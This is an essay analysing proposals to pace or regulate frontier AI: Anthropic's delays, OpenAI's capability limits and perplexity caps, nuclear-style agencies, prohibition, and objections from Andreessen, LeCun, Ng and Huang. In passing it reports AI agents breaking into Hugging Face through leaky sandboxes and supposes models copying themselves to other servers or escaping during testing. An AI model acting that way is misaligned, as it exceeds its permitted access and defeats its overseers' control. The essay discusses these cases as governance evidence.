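Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this extremely feeble. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. After reading Part 2, he thought 85 would have been fairer. He wants the driver to stop. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay before training its next model does even less, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

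These criticisms are fair about the length of the delay. But a company that has practised even a short wait will know whether its engineers can keep to it, and an embedded evaluator could check the records of which model they were using. A later law requiring a longer wait would then be easier to enforce. Lifland doesn't think much of the plan as a whole, but he thinks the practice is worthwhile for much the same reason.

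### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the day Part 2 came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how capable AI may become, whereas Amodei had focused on how fast its capabilities grow. The idea had been circulating for some weeks. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported in October that it was a major topic of conversation at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and non-profits.

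OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote, they added that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". Amodei's plan does not address this reason for limits. On Altman and Brockman's view, extra time for alignment research would not be enough by itself, because even if the research succeeded, people would still depend on decisions they couldn't follow.

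Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people themselves became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. That is a sensible place to start, since a company can hardly show that a model is safe if it cannot follow the model's actions.

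But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence. An aircraft manufacturer at least knows which standards its aircraft must meet and which agency certifies them. In September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI had also listed "building an automated AI researcher" among its goals, although it wanted people to remain part of the process. Somebody will have to decide whether the limit applies to such a system.

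### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman did suggest something to measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model reads three words one at a time and, before seeing each, has given the correct word a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Its perplexity is:

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as unsure as somebody choosing between four equally likely words.

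OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for this measure a week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that developers are mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is a good guide to progress in AI. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Developers can also measure perplexity while they are still training a model, so a regulator's limit could take effect before the model was finished, when an aviation-style agency would still be waiting for an application.

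Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into fragments differently and trains on different data.

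Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov compared the scores of 19 reasoning models on a general capabilities index with their perplexity and release date. Anyone can download the models' weights, and all were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, the models gained 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the remaining speed could plausibly be between 35% and 75%. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. A cap would also give those companies a strong incentive to put more effort into methods it didn't cover.

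Companies could also cheat. Ivanov notes that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of where AI stands "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, and nobody thinks those models were superintelligent. A regulator would need other tests to decide which score was dangerous. Perplexity is probably most useful as an alarm, since inspectors could treat a sudden drop as a sign that a company had made a large advance and examine the model closely.

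### An atomic agency for AI

OpenAI was more definite about enforcement in May 2023, when its leaders thought AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how widely a company deployed a system, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*.

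Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reports that they also suggested the leading projects might join a project run by major governments or accept a limit on their annual growth. OpenAI had therefore proposed a form of pacing more than three years before Amodei's essay, when he thinks slowing down made little sense. The 2026 statement has a more detailed yardstick than the 2023 proposal, but it does not provide for inspectors.

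The International Atomic Energy Agency is an encouraging precedent in some ways and a poor one in others. Its inspectors can weigh uranium, seal a container and check later whether anyone has opened it. Model weights are a file, so checking that the original is still in place would not show whether anyone had copied it. The data centres that train frontier models are much easier to find, which is why most plans for verification begin with computing power. The agency also has no police force, so it can report a country that breaks its promises, but other governments have to decide what to do.

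Anthropic drew on another nuclear precedent in June 2026, when it suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI. Scientific American reports that the company cited the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model and said that the leading laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors can't count slower progress as they counted missiles, and a laboratory could appear to slow down while improving an unreleased model. Embedded evaluators would help, but only in countries that let them in. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Amodei's proposals in September and November weaken that claim,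 though a 14-day wait is not enough to refute it.

VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis also backed a global approach on 30 November, endorsing a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a pact built on the principle that humans must always control AI. Few governments would object to that principle, but they would still have to agree on a limit and on who could inspect whom.

### Prohibition

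In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and OpenAI researcher Leo Gao signed it. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it.

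The signatories base their case on the companies' own statements that they are trying to build machines that surpass people at nearly everything and cannot yet guarantee control over them. Their proposal leaves room for useful AI tools, such as the software hospitals use to read scans. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense and simply required adequate safety measures. Drug law partly supports him, since it also forbids a new product until the maker has proved that it is safe. But a drug company knows it has to persuade the FDA, whereas the statement does not name anyone who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus or the public had agreed.

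Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The signatories, by contrast, would not let anyone start building AI until there was good reason to think doing so was safe. Altman and Brockman's November statement is closer to the signatories' position, because under it a company would have to prove its safeguards before each step.

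In 2023 OpenAI argued that prohibition would require something like a "global surveillance regime" and might fail even then, The Decoder reported. This objection gets stronger as the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls, because inspectors would have more places to watch. A prohibition might therefore work for some years but not forever, and its supporters need to say what should happen in the meantime.

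Delay would also do harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent every death, which is far more than anybody promises, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people, so a year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still save more lives on average, even without counting future generations. But delay would save lives on balance only if it made AI safer. If careful companies stopped and a reckless one carried on, people would wait longer for the cures and might face a greater risk.

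## The case against a regulator for AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects to slowing AI at all. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder". A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted that AI would speed up economic growth, create new industries and raise wages.

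Andreessen's language is extreme, but regulators do have the weakness he worries about. If an agency approves something that kills people, newspapers report it and Congress holds hearings, but if it holds back something that would have saved people, their families never find out. So an agency that wants to avoid blame will tend to be too cautious.

How many lives it costs depends on how long the agency takes. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and that a government test holds back every new model by 60 days without slowing the research behind it. Each benefit then arrives 60 days late, at a total cost of up to 164,000 lives:

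1,000,000 × 60/365 ≈ 164,000

A seven-year review, about as long as a drug's, would lead to up to seven million deaths. This is an upper limit, because people could keep using older models while they waited. Amodei said at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference, that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value AI could offer even if its development froze (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If so, hospitals could save many people with existing models, though some cures may need better ones.

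Andreessen's argument is therefore much stronger against drug-style approval than against a 60-day test. But 164,000 lives is still a lot, and supporters of the test have to believe it would prevent at least that much harm. Many opponents think it would prevent very little, because they consider the danger imaginary or decades away.

### A danger decades away

Zuckerberg answered Musk in a live video on 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk's speech to the governors. He called doomsday scenarios irresponsible and said that people who argued against AI were arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses for the sick. He accepted that people can use any technology badly and that its builders should be careful, but he found calls to slow down hard to understand. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

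Several experts thought Musk was worrying far too early. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said most of the 300 leading AI researchers he had surveyed thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. The futurist Martin Ford thought the danger Musk described was probably at least 30 to 50 years off. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Musk's fear a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming," he said. He wanted a better-informed public and research on "AI guardians" instead of a new agency. These guardians would be AI systems that monitor other AI systems and help keep them within the law.

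Walsh also called Musk alarmist about the risk of extinction, but he still wanted governments to start regulating the "stupid AI" of 2017 immediately, including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons.

LeCun made the best-known version of the argument on X in May 2024, while he was still at Meta. He wrote that nobody had a design for a system smarter than a house cat, so it was far too early to work urgently on controlling superhuman ones. He compared such urgency to demanding in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet, a way to control aircraft that carried hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Jet travel later became very safe because engineers spent decades refining it, and LeCun expected the same of AI.

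LeCun is right that nobody in 1925 could have written useful rules for jet airliners. But in 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the Department of Commerce licensed pilots, certified aircraft as airworthy, investigated accidents and wrote rules for the aeroplanes of the day. By 1952, when the first jet airliner entered service in Britain, governments had inspectors, accident records and the power to ground an aircraft. The British government used that power in 1954, after two of the new jets broke up in the air within three months. The history of aviation supports LeCun's case against writing detailed rules for superintelligence now, but it also supports starting an agency early and letting it learn.

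His comparison also assumes that today's systems are far from dangerous. LeCun still believed this on 12 October 2026, when he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, he said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear. He also said that AI was only reproducing knowledge people had already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Researchers build AI out of mathematics and software, so his exception covers the abilities that recursive self-improvement would need most.

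Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun also has "zero concerns" about the recent accidents. LeCun said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had done exactly what their developers asked, and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Amodei considers the same agents misaligned. Both could be right if the developers set a goal and the agents chose a method that nobody wanted.

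Safety regulators exist to prevent avoidable accidents, so LeCun's claim that such accidents are "totally preventable" is a poor reason to oppose a regulator. If he is right about the cause, an inspector who knew about computer security could have found the leak without needing a view on superintelligence.

Leading AI scientists disagree about the danger. LeCun dismisses it, but Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, both fear it. CBS News reported Bengio's view in November 2026 under the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

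Andreessen asked in 2023 how anybody could test the claim that AI might kill everyone, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. Both sides could agree in advance on some warning signs, such as a model copying itself onto another server without permission. Compulsory tests for these signs would be one way to answer him, although they could not rule out a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

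### Regulating uses instead of models

In June 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, argued against SB 1047 in his newsletter *The Batch*. This California bill would have made the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go in a blender, a dialysis machine, a car or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful, and people would lose dialysis machines as well as bombs. He thought governments should regulate the blender and the bomb instead of the motor.

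He drew on the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that safety is not a property of a model. If somebody asks a model for a polite email to a bank's customers, the model has no way to determine whether that person works for the bank or plans to attach a fraudulent link. The text is harmless in either case, so no test of the model would reveal the fraud. The email provider has a better chance of stopping it.

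Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case on 17 September 2026 at King Charles's meeting on AI in Scotland. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Regulate the products*, Huang said that AI is a technology and that governments should regulate the products companies make with it. Healthcare and transport already have rules. If an AI product goes wrong and existing laws do not cover the problem, he would add to those laws.

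Within two months of his remark about the Pacific, Etzioni had moved to a similar position. *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni, 2017) proposed regulating the "tangible impact" of AI systems, such as the safety of self-driving cars, rather than the whole ill-defined field. It suggested three rules: an AI system should obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and keep confidential information unless the source agrees to its release. It also called for every AI to have an "impregnable 'off switch'". But an off switch is a feature of the system itself, not of any particular use, and somebody would have to check that it worked, because loss of control is, in effect, the failure of that switch.

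Regulating how AI is used makes sense for most everyday AI. A new agency would know less about medicine than the FDA and less about cars than NHTSA. A company that uses AI to turn down loan applicants because of their race breaks the same law as one that does so without AI.

The approach works less well for dangers that arise before anyone has a use in mind. An unreleased model that escapes during testing, for example, is not yet part of a medical device or a car. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) lists existential risk from superintelligence among the AI problems that no existing agency covers. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, doubts that traditional regulation suits AI, so he has no reason to exaggerate the gap.

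One of Huang's own comparisons also weakens his case. He said that developers should test AI properly before release, just as people do not release an omelette, a car or an aircraft engine until it is ready. Nobody needs government approval to serve an omelette, and carmakers certify their own cars. But the FAA issues type certificates for aircraft engines separately from the aircraft they power, even though an engine is only a component. An airline cannot easily assess the inside of a turbine for itself, and one design fault could affect hundreds of aircraft.

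An AI model resembles a jet engine in that a hospital buying diagnostic software usually cannot examine the model underneath, and a flaw in that model may affect every product built on it. But a jet engine has one main use, so the FAA knows what it has to withstand, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Ng's motor is the better comparison for an ordinary model, and the jet engine is better for a frontier model that could cause great harm on its own.

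### Whether customers would demand safety

Huang and Zuckerberg also think market pressure already gives companies a reason to make AI safe. At Dreamforce on 15 September 2026, Huang said companies should pause if a product isn't safe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He treated safety as a problem for engineers rather than lawyers, according to Сизов's *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia* (2026). Zuckerberg wrote on X the same day that people won't want AI agents that fail to do what they ask, so companies have a strong incentive to make agents that do. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) describes the post, in which he also said companies already face "significant liability" for harm.

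Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers can see. If an AI agent books flights for the wrong day, its users will switch to another. Meta delayed its agent, Muse, for several months to make it safer, without an official ordering it to.

But customers mainly care about what an agent does for them, and it may harm somebody else. A criminal, for example, wants an agent that obeys him perfectly. Hugging Face did not have to be OpenAI's customer to suffer from its test, and a model that a company uses only internally has no outside customers to lose. Сизов also objects that even well-meaning companies sell faulty products because they do not foresee the consequences. Market pressure cannot correct a fault before somebody notices it.

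### Soft law instead of an agency

Marchant's article begins with Musk's post of 26 November 2017. Marchant notes that governments regulate food, drugs, aircraft and cars "very differently", but dismisses this as a quibble. The differences matter more than he allows because Musk never chose between the four, though Marchant's main argument applies to all of them.

He argues that AI spans too many industries and agencies for any one agency to coordinate a response. AI also develops faster than agencies can write rules, which scholars call the pacing problem, and nobody can predict its risks and benefits well enough to write the rules in advance. Governments also hesitate to hold back their own industries. In 2019 he expected no comprehensive regulation for some time, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and badly designed response.

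Until then, he thinks, most AI governance will have to be soft law, meaning standards and codes that set expectations without direct legal force. An engineering society can revise a standard without going through government rulemaking. Several groups can try different approaches at once, and companies in many countries can adopt the one that works.

Marchant is frank about the drawbacks. Responsible companies comply and irresponsible ones do not, and some use a code to look as though they are dealing with a problem. The wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance. He therefore proposes several ways to enforce soft law indirectly:

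- An insurer can refuse to cover a company that does not manage its AI risks properly.
- A business can require its suppliers to have a certificate showing that they follow a particular code.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks the promise.
- A court can treat failure to follow a recognized standard as evidence of carelessness when somebody sues over an injury.

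The White House accord of September 2026 is soft law of this kind, and these methods could strengthen it. For example, an insurer could ask to see the outside auditor's report. But the Federal Trade Commission could do little to enforce a promise as vague as making sure that controls work "as intended". Also, none of the four methods applies to a company that made no promise, needs no insurance and has not yet hurt anyone.

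Soft law can also be slow. Marchant mentions fourteen AI standards that the engineering society IEEE planned to finish by the end of 2021. The one on algorithmic bias did not appear until January 2025. Writing a precise standard for a new technology takes time whoever does it, and a voluntary body needs broad agreement among its members.

A government agency does not have to put everything in detailed regulations. The FAA, for example, can write special conditions for a single unusual design. An AI agency with similar powers could keep up better than one that had to amend its rules for every new model, though companies would find its decisions harder to predict.

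Marchant calls soft law second best and does not want it to replace regulation forever. He supports traditional rules for the parts of AI that suit them, and expects some voluntary standards to become law as people gain experience. *Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023) still called soft law an agile and effective approach. His argument is mainly about which rules to try first. Amodei followed much the same order when he supported disclosure laws for several years before asking for binding tests.

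### Open models and small models

Requiring approval before release would most burden developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and change. In July 2026 officials in Washington were debating such open-weight models after the Chinese startup Moonshot released a new one. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Huang and other technology leaders warned that restrictions could weaken cybersecurity and leave power with a few closed providers. He told members of the House on 1 December that researchers can use open models to evaluate AI systems and their safety, and that startups can build businesses on them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026).

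One problem is that the cost of government review could burden small developers most. If a review cost the developer $2 million, a company that spent $1 billion on a model would pay an extra 0.2%. A university that spent $200,000 on a specialized model for reading X-rays would pay ten times what the model cost, and if it planned to give the model away, it would have no sales to recover the money from.

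Modified versions are even harder to regulate. A drug company generally needs new approval before it changes a formulation, but thousands of people may adapt one open model, each for a different purpose. Requiring approval for every version would prevent most of them from being released, while approving only the original would not cover the modified versions that many people use. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. An evaluator would therefore have to test an open model with its safeguards removed, and many capable models might fail that test.

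A regulator could exempt small developers, as Anthropic's framework does, which would answer much of the objection about cost. The university in the example would fall far below the framework's thresholds. But when Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he pointed out that a small specialized model could be as dangerous as a large one. A small model designed to help biologists alter viruses might deserve more attention than a very large chatbot, so a rule that exempts all small models will miss some of the risk.

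Thresholds do not help large open developers either. Anthropic's framework would require companies above its thresholds to guard their model weights. A developer cannot guard weights it has published, so without an exception the rule would amount to a ban on the largest open models. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei and Huang have disagreed about open models all year.

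The best reply to Huang is that nobody can recall an open model the way a carmaker recalls a car. If someone discovers a month after release that an open model gives good instructions for making a pathogen, copies are already on computers around the world. A regulator could prevent the harm only before release. So approval is most useful for open models, even though it would also burden them most.

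Whether the burden is worth it depends on how much danger the open model adds. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should measure this danger against what somebody could already do with closed models and the internet. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. If a closed model with weak safeguards offers the same help, blocking the open one achieves little. A regulator that made the comparison would probably approve most open models and concentrate on the few that were well ahead of everything else available.

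### What each objection rules out

The objections to an AI regulator apply much more strongly to some kinds of agency than to others. Opponents often argue as though any regulator would work like the FDA. A government could instead set up an accident investigator like the NTSB, with no power over releases, or require tests and audits without making companies wait for permission to release their systems.

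| Objection | Investigating accidents | Compulsory tests and audits | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives (Andreessen) | Hardly applies | Applies only if the work slows research | Applies more the longer the wait |
| The existential danger is speculative (Zuckerberg, Etzioni, LeCun) | Weak, because smaller accidents already happen | Weak for tests of misuse, stronger for tests of loss of control | Strong if extinction is the only reason for approval |
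| Regulate uses, not models (Ng, Huang) | Applies, since existing agencies could investigate their own industries | Applies | Applies |
| Agencies are too slow (Marchant) | Weak, because an investigator needs few detailed rules | Applies to fixed tests, which go out of date | Strong, because an outdated rule could block a safe model |
| Rules burden open and small models (Huang) | Hardly applies | Applies to developers who cannot afford an audit | Strongest for open models that people modify |

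Only the objection about uses applies to every new AI regulator, and it fails where no existing agency has authority, such as when a model escapes from a laboratory. The other four are mostly reasons to avoid long reviews and rigid rules. Together they make a strong case against regulating AI the way the United States regulates drugs, but a much weaker one against an independent body that investigates accidents, because such a body would delay nothing and would give both sides better evidence about the danger.

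### Where Meta, LeCun and Huang stood by December 2026

LeCun's opinion has changed little since he left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which aims to build a different kind of AI from today's language models. In 2024 he used jets as an analogy to argue that safety rules for superintelligence were premature. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. The two views are compatible, but in the second he concedes that AI needs standards. Passenger jets became safe under government standards as well as through good engineering.

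Zuckerberg's view has changed more. In 2017 he found it hard to understand why anybody would slow AI down. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta, long the most prominent American supporter of open models, would have to be careful about which ones it published. By September 2026 he was saying that every lab should move "at the pace required to train its models safely" and spend most of its computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he still opposed a coordinated slowdown. Euronews' *Meta-KI-Chef warnt* (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned in November that society must not hand control to superintelligence. Meta's leaders now take loss of control seriously, though Zuckerberg wants each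 company to deal with it alone.

Huang's position on regulation has shifted. In June 2026 he told the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *AP Exclusive*). He compared adapting to AI with adapting to cars, when people built pavements and crossings and stopped letting children play in the road. At Dreamforce in September he saw no need for new laws, but two days later in Scotland he accepted that some might be necessary. The following week he said that laboratories that cannot control their systems should shut down (TechSpot, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*). A reckless laboratory would probably shut down only if a government made it. At the end of the month both Huang and Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, thereby accepting outside auditors, at least voluntarily.

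Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December at a hearing on export controls for AI chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in her opening statement that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

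In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) again defended open models, partly because they help researchers examine AI's safety. He took no position on a safety regulator, and wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. In September he had thought that companies could handle AI safety by themselves. Smuggling is a different problem, because Nvidia does not control smugglers the way a laboratory controls its own experiments. But a developer whose model has been stolen is in much the same position as Nvidia, and cannot get the model back alone.

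## Whether self-interest explains the calls for regulation

Huang's company sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so people suspect he opposes a slowdown because it would reduce his sales. Critics think money also explains why Amodei and Altman call for regulation. They say the warnings advertise the product, since software that could end civilization must be powerful, and that the rules would shut out competitors. They also say that appealing to government gives a company an excuse for not stopping by itself.

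These accusations partly conflict, so evidence for one can count against another. A company that wants strict rules to crush its competitors is not bluffing when it asks for them, because a bluffing company would hope the rules are never adopted.

### Danger as advertising

Anthropic made one of its calls to slow down three days after moving to sell shares to the public, according to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The writer declines to assign a motive but mentions an analysis's claim that Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview to raise the company's valuation before the sale.

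The sale took place on 19 November and raised $81 billion, a record. Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model, and the shares closed up 15.9%, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. VandeHei and Allen note that on the same day Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack encryption. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors reward caution, since they may have been responding to the disclosure.

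Advertising explains some warnings better than others. A model that finds flaws in every major operating system would interest anybody with software to protect. Altman's account of the Hugging Face break-in would attract few customers. Public warnings also help people who sue, such as the consumers who based their complaint alleging an illegal slowdown pact on executives' remarks.

Several leaders warned about AI before they had anything to advertise. Altman published his essay on superhuman machines ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. Amodei points out that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, when he co-wrote the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about five years before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that neither of them invented the fear to sell chatbots. But by May 2015 the danger had already become a reason to start a company. That month Altman suggested to Musk,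 in an email that became public through their lawsuit, that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

### Rules that a competitor cannot afford

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the usual outcome, because companies care more about the rules for their industry than anybody else does. A company can influence those rules without bribing anyone, by writing the first draft of a bill, lending the government its experts and proposing its own practices as the legal standard.

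VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious regulatory capture. He said the plan would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab whose product is a single family of models. Such costs do not grow with the size of the business. Sacks thought the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models companies are now building.

Suppose a safety review costs $5 million per model. A large laboratory earns $20 billion a year from one model, and a small firm earns $100 million from ten models, each adapted to a different industry. The reviews would take these shares of a year's revenue:

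Large laboratory: $5 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.025%

Small firm: (10 × $5 million) ÷ $100 million = 50%

A large laboratory could easily absorb the cost of complying with the rule, but a small firm would probably close, even if the people who wrote the rule had never thought about competition.

Anthropic's answer is to exempt small firms. The small firm in the example would fall below the thresholds for revenue and research spending in Anthropic's framework, so it would pay nothing. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that laws in California and New York use a similar revenue limit, but adds that startups say the limit does not spare them higher costs. A startup might still suffer if its customers demanded the same paperwork from every supplier, or if it had to prepare for outgrowing the exemption.

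Sacks also objects to the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is about 100 times lower than the figure for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic had some ideas that "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about the number, which looks low for a rule about frontier models. But the threshold matters much less if the bill also keeps the framework's financial test, and Congress could raise it.

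Anthropic's main competitors are OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, all of which could easily pay for a review. Sacks replies that small specialized models put pressure on the large companies by being cheaper and faster. That gives Anthropic some reason to want those models gone, but rules that burden only small firms would not protect it from the competitors most likely to overtake it.

### Asking permission to stop

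*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) takes its title from Sacks's other complaint, that companies do not need permission to slow down. Anthropic gave this complaint some support in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. The old policy required a stop when a model reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain the model was safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

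The executive may have been right that stopping alone is dangerous, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge. A promise to stop is valuable because it applies even when stopping would hurt the company. This gives legislators good reason to prefer a law to another promise, and Amodei now recommends a law too.

### Karpf's argument about conscience and money

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more interesting case than the usual charge of hypocrisy. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, which he does not believe of Altman or Musk, but he thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, the pursuit of money shapes the development of any new technology and distorts good intentions in predictable ways, so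 a company cannot keep its moral concern and its commercial interest aligned for long, however decent its chief executive is.

Amodei believes they can coincide, at least partly. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, gains from it, and so pushes its competitors to copy it. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media can have a similar effect.

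Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His theory therefore gives a moral reason for being first, which any company already wants. That would make it hard for him to notice if the theory stopped being true, though it doesn't make the theory false.

The charge of self-interest is weak evidence against any particular proposal for regulation, because it can be made against all of them. Karpf complains that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was in the lead when he made them, and a limit on everyone's speed does tend to keep the leader in front. OpenAI's later proposal for a ceiling on capability would suit a company in second place, because it could hold the leader at a threshold while others caught up. But if the two companies had swapped plans, a critic could have said that Anthropic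 wanted a ceiling so that nobody could pass it, and that OpenAI wanted a speed limit so that Anthropic could not pull away.

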